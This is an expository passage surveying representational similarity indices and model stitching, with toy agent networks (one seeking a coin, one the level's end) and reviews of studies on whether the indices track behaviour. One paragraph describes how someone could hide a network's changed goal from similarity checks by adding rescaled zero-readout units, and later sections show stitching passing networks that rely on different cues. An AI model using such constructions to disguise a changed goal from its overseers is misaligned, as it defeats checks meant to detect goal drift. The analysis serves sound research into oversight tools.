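The perfect correlation between the similarity matrices of A and D is a coincidence. D's useless unit is active on only one training input, so it changes only the diagonal of the matrix, which this index leaves out. If the useless unit were 10 · ReLU(2 − c) instead, with activations of 20, 10 and 0, the entries above the diagonal would change from 0, 0 and 2 to 200, 0 and 2. The correlation with A would drop from 1 to −0.49, while CKA with A would rise from 0.68 to 0.99. The function is the same in both cases, so the low correlation in the second case and the lower CKA in the first are both false alarms.

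### The range of scores open to one function

The false alarm over D is an example of a general problem. Each hidden unit adds a term to the similarity matrix, equal to the product of its activations on the two inputs being compared. B's uncentred matrix has the same two terms as A's, except that the ReLU(c) term is multiplied by 4. D's has A's two terms plus a third, which adds 100 to the entry comparing input 0 with itself.

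For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Theiss and colleagues divide these terms into essential and auxiliary ones. Essential terms come from units that bend along the lines where the network's function bends, and every network in the symmetry orbit needs at least one unit for each such line. Auxiliary terms come from constant units and from units whose bends cancel out. Rescaling the units can give each term any positive weight, so a re-encoding can shrink an essential term but never remove it, and can make the auxiliary terms arbitrarily large.

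Networks in one orbit can differ in how well they correlate with a fixed reference matrix, which could come from another network or from brain recordings. The range of possible correlations grows with network width until it reaches its limits at some finite width. These limits depend on the activation function, the probe inputs and the reference, but not on the function the networks compute. Two networks that compute entirely different functions can therefore reach the same scores.

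The range is widest when the probe inputs are affinely independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others with weights that add up to 1. For any reference, networks computing the same function can then have correlations arbitrarily close to 1 and to −1. Almost any set of n inputs qualifies if each input consists of at least n − 1 numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical set of up to 3,073 photographs would qualify. The smallest network in the orbit needs at most n(n − 1)/2 − 1 additional units to reach these limits, or 4,949 for 100 photographs.

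The training inputs of the coin game don't qualify, because input 1 is the average of inputs 0 and 2, but the drop to −0.49 shows that large changes are still possible. Theiss and colleagues give a similar example with exclusive-or, where the two families of solutions have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. They took a solution from one family, added a unit with zero readout, then duplicated and rescaled that unit. This made the solution's similarity matrix closely resemble that of the other family without changing the function the network computes.

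The same construction can also make these indices miss a difference in goals. Suppose someone adds copies of A's two units to C, sets the copies' readout weights to zero, and multiplies their incoming weights by a large number. C's similarity matrix then approaches a multiple of A's on any probe inputs, including those where the coin and the end of the level are apart, but C still heads for the end of the level. Someone could use this method to hide a changed goal, though a check for units with large activations and no effect on the output would expose it.

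A network's goal can change while its hidden layer stays the same. Reversing the signs of network A's two readouts makes the agent avoid the coin instead of seeking it, but leaves the hidden activations unchanged on every possible input. A similarity index applied to the hidden layer therefore cannot detect the change, whatever probe inputs are used.

Braun and colleagues had earlier proved that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with the same representation. In simulations, they randomly varied the networks' weights while keeping the task solved, and compared the similarity matrices at each step. The correlations fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Linear regression gave slightly higher scores on average for networks with the same function, but the scores depended mostly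 on the type of solution each network had reached.

### Smallest-norm solutions

As a remedy, both groups propose restricting the comparison to networks that perform their task with the smallest possible weights or activations. Braun and colleagues consider two rules for linear networks. One minimises the sum of all squared weights, and the other minimises the sum of the squared hidden activations on the training data and the squared readouts. Under either rule, the hidden representation is unique up to rotation and reflection, so the training data determine the similarity matrix. The two rules lead to different matrices, however, so comparing a network that follows one rule with a network that follows the other can still give a false alarm.

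Theiss and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Within a symmetry orbit, they choose the networks of a given width with the smallest sum of squared weights, biases and readouts. All these networks have the same similarity matrix under two conditions:

- Units that bend along the essential lines must be able to produce the network's linear residual without help from other units, and without readouts that work against one another along the same line.
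- The contributions of the different lines to that residual must be linearly independent, so that there is only one way to divide each line's readout between units facing in opposite directions.

The auxiliary terms then vanish, and the weight of each essential term depends on the aggregate rescaled readout of its line, so a unit's influence on the similarity matrix now reflects its influence on the output.

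The example networks meet both conditions. The sum of squares is 5 for A, 7.25 for B and 205 for D, and the smallest possible sum for their function is 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83. Each network reaches this minimum by keeping ReLU(c) with a readout of 1 and changing the other unit to 0.84 · ReLU(c − 1) with a readout of 1.19. All three then have the same similarity matrix, and both false alarms disappear.

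Comparing similarity matrices still fails to distinguish C from A. C reaches its own smallest sum with the same two units but with e in place of c, and its similarity matrix on the training inputs equals A's. The rule for activations has the same weakness in the linear coin game. The agent that pursues the coin, the one that pursues the end of the level and the one that avoids the coin all have the same activations in training, so they tie for the minimum.

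It is less clear whether trained networks come close to these minima. Braun and colleagues trained a digit classifier from small initial weights and found that its similarity matrix reflected the ten classes, as expected of a smallest-norm solution. They also proved that, for linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights selects solutions that follow the rule for activations, while good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. But they leave open how training would reach such a solution. Penalties on large weights push training toward one, but they don't guarantee that a network will still be close to it after someone compresses or edits the network.

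### Symmetric inputs

Weight penalties can also fail to single out one similarity matrix when the inputs are symmetric. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) demonstrates this with inputs on a circle. Its simplest network has four ReLU units, each most active for one of four directions spaced 90 degrees apart. If these directions and the readouts rotate together by any angle φ, the network still reproduces its input perfectly.

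The similarity matrix nevertheless changes. For four test inputs, also 90 degrees apart, the entry for two neighbouring inputs is sin φ · cos φ, which is 0 when the units point straight at the test inputs and ½ when they point halfway between them. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained such networks with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and a penalty on large weights. The angle φ never stopped drifting, and the similarity matrix changed with it. Separate training runs ended at different angles.

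This doesn't contradict the uniqueness result of Theiss and colleagues, because the four-unit network violates its first condition. Since the network computes a linear function, its units come in opposite pairs whose bends cancel. That leaves no essential lines, and so no essential units that could produce the linear residual. The sum of squared weights is also the same at every angle, so the penalty does not determine the angle.

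Wider networks reduce the effect if each unit keeps responding to half the circle. When the number of units n is a multiple of 4, the normalised similarity of two inputs varies by at most (2/n) · tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for 4 units and about 0.02 for 16. But training doesn't always use the extra units. In networks with 15 hidden units, noisy training aligned the units into four groups that acted like four single units, and a penalty on activity silenced all but four units.

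The same pattern appeared in 1,000 networks trained to reproduce rotated versions of a single handwritten character. Among networks with 15 active units, CKA fell steadily as the difference in angle between two networks grew, with a correlation of −0.91. The error of the reproduced images had almost no relation to the angle. From the CKA scores alone, a researcher could easily conclude that some of these networks had learned something different.

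Such differences are harmless only if the symmetry leaves the task unchanged. Swapping c and e, which turns A into C, is also a symmetry of the training inputs, but it changes the goal.

### Models with similar outputs

So far, the networks compared have mostly had exactly equal outputs, at least in training, but the outputs of real models are only approximately equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, examines whether close outputs imply similar representations in models that assign a probability to each of several labels. These include language models, whose labels are the possible next tokens. Such a model computes a vector f(x) for the input x and a vector g(y) for each label y, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)).

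If two such models assign equal probabilities to every label on every input, an invertible linear map turns one model's f into the other's, so CCA would not wrongly indicate a difference at this last layer. The result requires vectors of the same length in both models and a diversity condition. The condition is that the vectors f(x) and the differences between the vectors g(y) must each vary in every direction of the space. A unit with zero readout, like the third unit of D, violates this condition.

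Approximate equality offers no such guarantee when measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which standard training minimises. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities, weighting each label by its probability under the first model, so large differences on unlikely labels add little to the total. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 99.8%, 0.15% and 0.05%, and a second model swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only about 0.001, but the models rank different actions second.

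Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have nearly identical output distributions but dissimilar representations. They take a model whose vectors f(x) form one cluster per label, and build a second by rearranging the clusters together with their label vectors. For every input, both models give the same label the highest probability but rank the others differently. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more confident, so the KL divergence between their outputs shrinks towards zero while the vectors f(x) don't change. In a simulation, lengthening the label vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA stayed at about 0.001.

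A low similarity score for these two models reflects a real difference between their functions. The order of the less likely actions matters as soon as the best one is unavailable, as with the agent that preferred X to Z and Z to Y. Comparing the representations reveals this difference even though the KL divergence is small.

Ordinary training can also produce this kind of difference. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional representations had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. The mean CCA between their representations was 0.55. The KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, which is not small, so the example shows that models with nearly equal performance can have different representations, but not that models with nearly equal outputs can.

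Nielsen and colleagues define the log-likelihood variance distance, which lets them bound how dissimilar two models' representations can be. Roughly, it rescales each model's log-probabilities by how much they vary, then measures how unevenly the two models differ across inputs and across labels. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of representational dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is the length of the vectors. The bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M), and the distances between the CIFAR-10 models were far above that.

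A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler measure. A model's logits are the scores f(x) · g(y) before their conversion into probabilities, shifted so that they average zero for each input. The logit distance d is the square root of the average squared difference between two models' logits. For the two models that swap their second and third choices, it is about 1.55, against a KL divergence of 0.001. The paper proves that

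mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ),

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the weakest of the M main directions in which they vary. The bound is strong when the models' logits are close and the first model makes real use of all its directions.

KL divergence can also bound the logit distance d if no label ever has a probability below some τ, but the bound is too loose to help. In this bound, d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 possible tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

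The difference matters for distillation, which trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to match the teacher's probabilities, measured by KL divergence, and others to match its logits.

| Data | Student trained on | Accuracy | Mean CCA with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points, 7 labels | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Artificial points, 7 labels | Squared logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 |
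| CIFAR-100 photographs | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Squared logit distance | 49.3% | 0.763 |

In a third experiment, the teacher's representations of bird images also encoded attributes such as the colour of the crest. A linear classifier scored just above the 3% expected by chance when recovering these attributes from the KL-trained students, and far higher with the logit-trained students. However, the logit-trained students also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher on the bird images and the artificial points, so part of their advantage may be that they matched the teacher more closely.

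Logits are therefore a better target than probabilities for checking whether a compressed model has kept its goal. But the logit distance is averaged over a particular input distribution. If A and C fed their scores into such a model as logits, their distance on the training inputs would be zero, and the theorem would correctly guarantee that their representations match on those inputs.

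## Whether similarity indices track behaviour

Similarity indices fail worst on hand-built networks such as D. If ordinary training rarely produces such networks, the indices could still be useful in practice. To find out, researchers collect trained networks known to behave differently and check whether the indices detect the differences.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, evaluate a similarity index like a medical test. It should be sensitive, responding to changes that affect what a network does, and specific, remaining unaffected by changes that don't.

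They first ran two informal checks on BERT. To test specificity, they compared copies pretrained from different random starting points. PWCCA, the weighted form of CCA, gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two copies than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. CKA did better, since it could distinguish the matching layer of another copy from layers 4 and 10 of the same copy.

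To check sensitivity, they deleted a representation's principal components, which are its main directions of variation, starting with the smallest. They counted the damage as detected once the index gave a larger distance than it does between two copies of the network with different starting points. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier could judge the sentiment of film reviews from what was left. Its accuracy was 80% on the full representation, compared with 50% for guessing.

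| Index | Components deleted before detection | Classifier's accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

A simplified case explains the order. Suppose two representations vary along the same directions but by different amounts. CCA does not depend on the amounts. The Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences between the amounts. CKA uses the squares of the amounts, so the largest few dominate the result and losing the rest barely changes it.

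For their main tests, Ding and colleagues collected sets of representations and, in each set, took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. They ranked the others by their distance from the reference, as measured by the similarity index, ranked them again by the gap in accuracy, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the index orders the representations exactly as their accuracy does.

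| What varies | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining run of BERT | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Deleted components and pretraining run of BERT | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run of BERT | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs of a smaller BERT | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
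| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs of a smaller BERT | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training run of an image classifier | Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The last four rows concern distribution shift. HANS, which also appeared in the work on loss barriers, tests whether a model relies on word overlap. The 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT performed alike on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on the hard part of HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The indices partly tracked this variation even though Ding and colleagues computed them on ordinary examples only. This would be impossible in the coin game, because A and C have equal activations throughout training. Real sentences are more varied, so relying on word overlap presumably leaves traces in the activations even where it gives the right answer.

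All the indices did badly in the last three rows. For sentences with numbers, the correlations at most layers were too weak to distinguish from chance. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied less on these sets than on HANS, or that differences from pretraining may have obscured the relevant ones. If the second explanation is right, an index would be more useful for comparing models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model than for comparing models pretrained separately.

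The Procrustes distance had the best average on text, at 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. The margin is small, and the main advantage of the Procrustes distance is that it never fell far behind the best index. The tests reduce behaviour to a single accuracy figure, so two classifiers that fail on different sentences can count as behaving the same.

### Models that rely on shortcuts

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, built a much larger benchmark, with 24 indices, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (such as papers linked by citations). It has six tests:

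| Test | What the index should do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Score two models as less similar the more their accuracy differs |
| Output difference | Score two models as less similar the more their individual predictions differ |
| Random labels | Separate models that learned correct labels from models that memorised random ones |
| Shortcut features | Separate models by how far they rely on an artificial cue |
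| Augmentation | Separate models by how heavily their training inputs were distorted |
| Layer order | Score two layers of a model as less similar the further apart they are |

The shortcut test comes closest to the problem of telling A from C. In the image version, each training photograph contained a small coloured dot in a random place, and each class had its own colour. The researchers trained five models on photographs whose dot always had the colour of its class, five on photographs where it did so 75% of the time, and five on photographs with randomly coloured dots. The text version put the cue in a word-like token before the sentence or in the prompt, and the graph version added it to the input numbers. To confirm that the groups behaved differently, the researchers measured accuracy on test inputs with random cues, where models that relied on the cue did worse.

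They also used inputs with random cues as probes, which makes the test much easier than comparing A and C on their training data. The equivalent in the coin game would be to record activations on all nine combinations of c and e from 0 to 2. A's activations depend only on c and C's only on e. Because c and e vary independently across these combinations, the CKA between A and C drops from 1 to 0, while it stays at 0.99 for A and B and 0.68 for A and D. CKA therefore rates the network with the changed goal as less similar to A than either harmless re-encoding.

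To score an index, Klabunde and colleagues used it to rank all pairs of models by similarity. The score is 1 if every pair from the same group ranks above every pair from different groups, and a random order gives about 0.29. The table shows averages over seven classifiers trained on part of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), six combinations of language model and dataset, and ten combinations of graph network and dataset. For each input, neighbour overlap lists the ten nearest neighbours in each of the two representations, then divides the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one.

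| Index | Images | Text | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Procrustes distance | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Linear CKA | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of similarity matrices | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Correlation matching | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Linear regression | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| SVCCA | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

For images, most indices separated the groups almost perfectly. For text, the results depended heavily on the model. The Procrustes distance scored 1.00 for SmolLM2, the benchmark's largest language model, when the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, but only 0.43 for BERT on film reviews.

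Even the near-perfect scores need some caution, because the groups had different training data and an index could succeed by detecting any effect of that difference. A and C, however, fit the same data. Models within a group differed only in their random seeds and in details of the cues. The test therefore shows that indices can be insensitive to ordinary variation between training runs, but it doesn't cover a deliberate re-encoding such as D. A ranking also provides no threshold for judging a single pair of models.

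The output-difference test is harder because its models differ only in their random seeds. Across the seven ImageNet classifiers, the correlation between CKA and the difference in predicted probabilities ranged from −0.13 to 0.30. On the same kinds of classifier, CKA separated the shortcut groups almost perfectly. CKA is evidently much better at detecting a large, deliberately introduced difference than at ranking small differences that arise by chance.

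### Why no index wins everywhere

Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap did best for images.

Part of the reason is that the tests define a difference between networks in different ways. One index in the benchmark subtracts one network's matrix of distances between inputs from the other's and measures the size of the result. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, it scored 1.00 on random labels and 0.57 on shortcuts, while CKA scored 1.00 on both. The first index responds to the overall size of the activations. Memorising random labels apparently changes that size, while a shortcut mostly changes which inputs lie close together.

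The Procrustes distance gives a cleaner comparison because the benchmark includes it both with and without rescaling the two representations to the same total size. For BERT on film reviews, the version with rescaling scored 0.49 on random labels, and the version without it scored 0.86. Ignoring overall scale is often sensible, since a later layer can undo a change in scale, but here it discarded most of the evidence.

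How well an index works also depends on the architecture. When PWCCA was used to order layers, the correlation between similarity and distance between layers was 1.00 for BERT but only 0.11 for ResNet-18. Each index ignores a fixed set of changes, but which changes matter for behaviour depends on the network and the task. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose an index to suit the task and may need to develop specialised ones. That advice is hard to follow in a safety check, where nobody knows in advance what kind of difference to look for.

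### Similar representations with different predictions

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, October 2025), a study of image classifiers, found a more basic problem. Earlier work by Haydn Jones and colleagues had suggested that networks learn similar representations, whatever their architecture, after adversarial training, which teaches them to withstand small input changes chosen to do the most harm. The 2025 paper tested this with CKA, the Procrustes distance, neighbour overlap and an index based on topology.

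On ImageNet, all four indices rose with robustness, as Jones and colleagues had predicted. But the classifiers' predictions on ordinary photographs matched less often as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only neighbour overlap rose significantly with robustness.

Two classifiers might have similar representations of the inputs on which they agree and dissimilar representations of those on which they disagree, and an average over all inputs could hide this. The researchers therefore split the ImageNet photographs by whether each pair of the most robust classifiers gave the same answer, and computed the indices separately for each set. Three of the four indices were higher for the photographs on which the classifiers disagreed. The fourth, neighbour overlap, was lower, but by less than one neighbour in ten.

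Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns the representation into class scores. The cause would then be the same as in the version of A whose reversed readouts make the agent avoid the coin.

To test this explanation, the researchers removed the final layers of the robust classifiers and trained new ones on the same representations. The new versions were less accurate, which usually lowers agreement, yet they agreed more often than the originals. The exceptions were pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new version performed poorly. This result supports the explanation, but the researchers don't explain why the indices should be higher for photographs that cause disagreement.

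High similarity in the last hidden layer is therefore not good evidence that two networks behave alike, even on the inputs used to compute it. It shows at most that the networks have similar information available, and their outputs also depend on their readouts. When both networks are available, the gap between similarity and behaviour is easy to close by comparing their outputs as well. It is harder to close for an earlier layer, where all the later layers act as the readout.

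The result also depends on the images. The researchers made "inverted" images by starting with a photograph of the wrong class and altering it until one classifier represented it almost like a chosen target. Such an image contains the target features that this classifier uses, but few of the others that normally accompany them. On inverted images, the classifiers' representations and predictions became more alike as robustness increased. So robust classifiers seem to rely on more similar features, even though they increasingly disagree about ordinary photographs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend using similarity indices for exploration and checking any findings with further experiments.

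### Ranking the indices by their match with behaviour

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared models' behaviour in more detail than accuracy gives. They tested 19 vision models, some of them untrained, on 20 datasets. Some datasets contained altered ImageNet photographs, such as objects reduced to silhouettes, and others were for new tasks, such as recognising flowers. For each model and dataset, they trained a linear classifier on the model's activations, then compared the classifiers' errors, including which images they got wrong and which classes they confused.

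This gave a behavioural similarity for every pair of models, which the researchers correlated with each index.

| Index | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| Correlation of similarity matrices | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| Mean CCA | 0.22 |

The top three all compare the overall geometry of the representations. Bo and colleagues think linear regression does poorly because it is too flexible, since it can predict an untrained network's activations quite well from a trained network's. Two differences between the studies may explain why CCA ranked low here when PWCCA did well on HANS. This study used the unweighted average, which Ding and colleagues found far worse than PWCCA. Its models also had very different architectures, whereas those in the HANS test were all copies of BERT.

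The ranking is useful, but the correlations probably overstate how well the top indices track behaviour. These indices also best separate trained models from untrained ones. The Procrustes distance separated the two groups by 3.73 standard deviations, compared with about 0.6 for CCA and linear regression. The behavioural measures also separate them clearly, so part of the correlation of 0.70 must reflect the difference between trained and untrained models, which nobody needs an index to detect. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only coarse differences between models.

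Their definition of behaviour is also a problem because it ignores each model's original final layer, where the robust classifiers diverged. Every model received a new linear classifier, so two models with the same representation and opposite readouts would count as behaving the same.

### How much the indices can still be used for

People who use similarity indices can reply that they never meant them to prove that two networks behave the same. An index may be good enough for comparing layers or stages of training, and even a moderate correlation with behaviour could help decide which models to test more closely. Bo and colleagues add that networks can reach similar outputs through different internal computations, so an index that does not track behaviour is not necessarily wrong.

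For layers, the evidence supports this reply. When Ding and colleagues varied the layer of BERT, CKA and the Procrustes distance had correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found that CKA identified corresponding layers almost perfectly. In ReSi, CKA similarity fell steadily with the distance between layers in BERT, ResNet-18 and a graph network, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. The evidence for training stages is weaker. The Procrustes distance easily distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, but none of these studies followed a network through the stages in between.

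Whether an index is good enough for screening depends on how strongly it correlates with behaviour. Suppose a developer has many fine-tuned versions of a model and can test only 10% of them thoroughly. With a rank correlation of 0.55, as on HANS, testing the versions furthest from the reference would catch a little over a third of the 10% that differ most in behaviour, assuming that index distance and behavioural difference are jointly normal. With a correlation of 0.07, as on sentences with numbers, it would catch about 12%, compared with 10% for versions picked at random. An index can therefore help to direct testing when the versions share a pretrained model, but the developer would still miss most of the worst cases and wouldn't know beforehand which correlation applied.

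All the networks in these studies are classifiers or models that supply representations to classifiers. None chooses a series of actions, so no experiment tests whether an index can detect a changed goal. The shortcut and HANS tests come closest, because a classifier that follows a coloured dot or counts shared words resembles an agent that heads for the end of the level. HANS is the closer match, since all 100 copies of BERT learned from the same examples and still generalised differently. But a classifier's reliance on a cue shows up in a single answer, while an agent's goal may affect only a choice many steps later, in a situation the probe inputs don't include.

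## Stitching one network to another

A similarity index compares two layers' activations but does not measure how the rest of each network uses them. Stitching measures some of this by joining the first layers of one network to the last layers of another and testing how well the joined network performs. If the second network's layers still perform well on the first network's activations, the two layers being compared are interchangeable in at least one sense.

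### The procedure

The researcher cuts each network at a chosen layer, freezes all its weights, and uses a small trainable map to connect the first layers of one network (the front model) to the last layers of the other (the end model). The map is usually affine, T(h) = Mh + b, where M is a matrix and b a vector. An affine map can reorder, rescale, rotate and mix the front model's units, so a re-encoding like B need not cause a false alarm. In image networks, whose layers hold a vector for each position in the picture, the same map acts at every position.

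For an input x, let F(x) be the front model's activations at the cut and G(x) the end model's own activations at its cut. Let R be the end model's remaining layers. On its own, the end model computes R(G(x)). The stitched network computes R(T(F(x))). Researchers fit T in one of three ways:

| Objective | What T minimises, on average over the data |
|---|---|
| True labels | loss between R(T(F(x))) and the correct answer y |
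| End model's outputs | loss between R(T(F(x))) and R(G(x)) |
| Direct matching | ‖T(F(x)) − G(x)‖² |

Direct matching is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. The other two methods need gradient descent, which usually starts from the direct-matching solution. The result of stitching is the stitched network's accuracy on fresh examples, often expressed as a fraction of the end model's accuracy.

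Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) argue in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that the first two objectives can be too forgiving and the third too strict. Training on labels or outputs rewards any T that leads to the right answer, even if T feeds the end model activations unlike any it normally receives. Direct matching penalises every difference in the activations, including differences that have no effect on the later layers. As a compromise, they propose matching the end model's activations at the cut and at every later layer up to the last hidden one.

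### The original case for stitching

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). Their hybrid image classifiers were often nearly as accurate as the originals, and the early layers could come from a network trained on a different task.

Two papers turned stitching into a way of comparing networks. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, trained pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers from different random starting points and stitched them at every layer. The error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, it rose by at most about 5 points when the front model had learned its features without labels and the end model with them. They conjecture that two runs of the same training procedure almost always produce networks that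 can be stitched at every layer. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tested three architectures and independently found that networks with the same architecture but different starting points fit together well.

Bansal and colleagues give several reasons to prefer stitching to CKA. If someone adds 1,000 random units to a layer, CKA falls, but a stitch can give them zero weight. Stitching also measures similarity in meaningful units, such as percentage points of accuracy, and can show which of two representations is better. For example, early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, whereas a symmetric index could only have shown that the two differed.

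The map might learn the task by itself, whatever the front model supplies. To test this, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the front model. The stitched network did badly, especially at later cuts, and they took this as evidence that an affine map is too weak to learn the task by itself.

Csiszárik and colleagues showed that CKA and stitching can give very different measures of similarity. They stitched a trained network to itself, starting with the identity map, and then trained the map to lower the CKA between its output and the original activations while preserving the network's outputs. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy. For ordinary pairs of similar networks, CKA after stitching averaged 0.92.

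The particle-physics study *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) found a divergence that nobody had engineered. It compared two transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, by whether they came from a top quark. The first network received every particle in the jet, and the second received a reduced description that leaves out most of the jet's branches. When each network accepted half of the top-quark jets, the first wrongly accepted one in every 291 other jets (a background rejection of 291), and the second wrongly accepted one in every 136.

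CKA between the two networks rose from 0.76 at the first layer to 0.93 at the fifth. But when Rai and Ganguly stitched the front of the reduced network to the end of the full one, background rejection rose only from 128 to 136 over the same layers. The reduced network's own later layers did no better with the same activations, so the problem was in the front layers' output. Rai and Ganguly then retrained the reduced network on a complete record of the branches. CKA now rose from 0.75 to 0.96, and stitched rejection from 134 to 242. At the fifth layer, retraining therefore nearly doubled stitched rejection while changing CKA only slightly.

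The choice of performance measure mattered as much as the choice of method. A more common measure is the chance that a network scores a random top-quark jet above a random other jet. By that measure, the stitched network stayed within 1% of the full one at every depth, because the missing information affected only about 0.6% of the other jets. A stitching score averaged over all inputs can hide a difference confined to a few of them, and a changed goal may well affect only a few inputs.

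### Scores for the four networks

The four example networks have one hidden layer, so the cut comes after it and the end model contains only the readout. For every pair of networks, direct matching on the three training inputs gives an affine map that fits perfectly. The map from A to B swaps the two activations and doubles one of them, while the map from A to C is the identity.

| Front model | End model | Error on training inputs | Stitched output, c = 2, e = 0 | End model's own output, c = 2, e = 0 |
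|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A | D | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A | C | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | A | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Stitching avoids the false alarm that CKA gave for D, because the map from D to A can drop the useless third unit. It still cannot distinguish C from A on the training inputs, in either direction. The stitches with C fail only at c = 2, e = 0, where A's hidden activations are (2, 1), the same as for the training input c = e = 2. The stitched network therefore outputs 3 there, regardless of what C would output.

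Even on this input, the result depends on what the stitched network is compared with. The correct score is 3, so the stitch from A to C would pass a check against correct answers. Only a comparison with C's own output shows the failure.

The stitched network in the table always computes the front model's function. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove a general version of this. If the map and the parts of both networks after the cut are linear, the lowest squared error a stitch can reach equals the lowest error of the front model. A stitch at the last hidden layer therefore tests whether the front model has learned the task and gives almost no information about the end model.

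### Stitching networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built the image-classifier equivalent of A and C. They gave each handwritten digit its own background colour, so that every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. A classifier can label these images correctly using the shape or the colour.

To control which cue a network learned, they trained networks on altered versions of the images:

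- For the digit model, the background colours were random and the label was the digit.
- For the colour model, the digits were random and the label was the colour.
- For the colour-only model, the images were plain patches of colour with no digit at all.

They then stitched each network to the end of the digit model using the standard procedure, which fits the map with true labels on the original images. Shape and colour agree in those images, so both cues were available. The colour model and the colour-only model, which had never seen a digit, could both be stitched successfully at all five cuts. Every stitched network was more accurate than the digit model by itself.

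Smith and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the map was picking out shape information passed on by the colour models' early layers. They stitched the colour-only model to a network trained on grey digits, and fitted and tested the map on plain colour patches without shapes. The stitched network classified 100% of the patches correctly at every cut. The baseline for success was 99.0%, the end model's accuracy on its own grey digits.

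Next, they removed the front model. They chose ten random vectors, one per class, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and fed these to the map in place of a network's activations. The noise was fully compatible with the digit model. In another experiment, they cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined it with a map trained to shift every answer by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, especially when the cut was later in the network.

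The same thing happened with larger networks and real data. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture. "Stylised" ImageNet replaces the texture of each photograph, so a network trained on it has to rely on shape. The birdsong network classifies ten species from pictures of the sound's frequencies.

| Front model or activations | End model | Accuracy, first cut | Accuracy, last cut | Baseline for the end model |
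|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stylised ImageNet | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylised ImageNet | ImageNet | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Birdsong | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise | ImageNet | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% |

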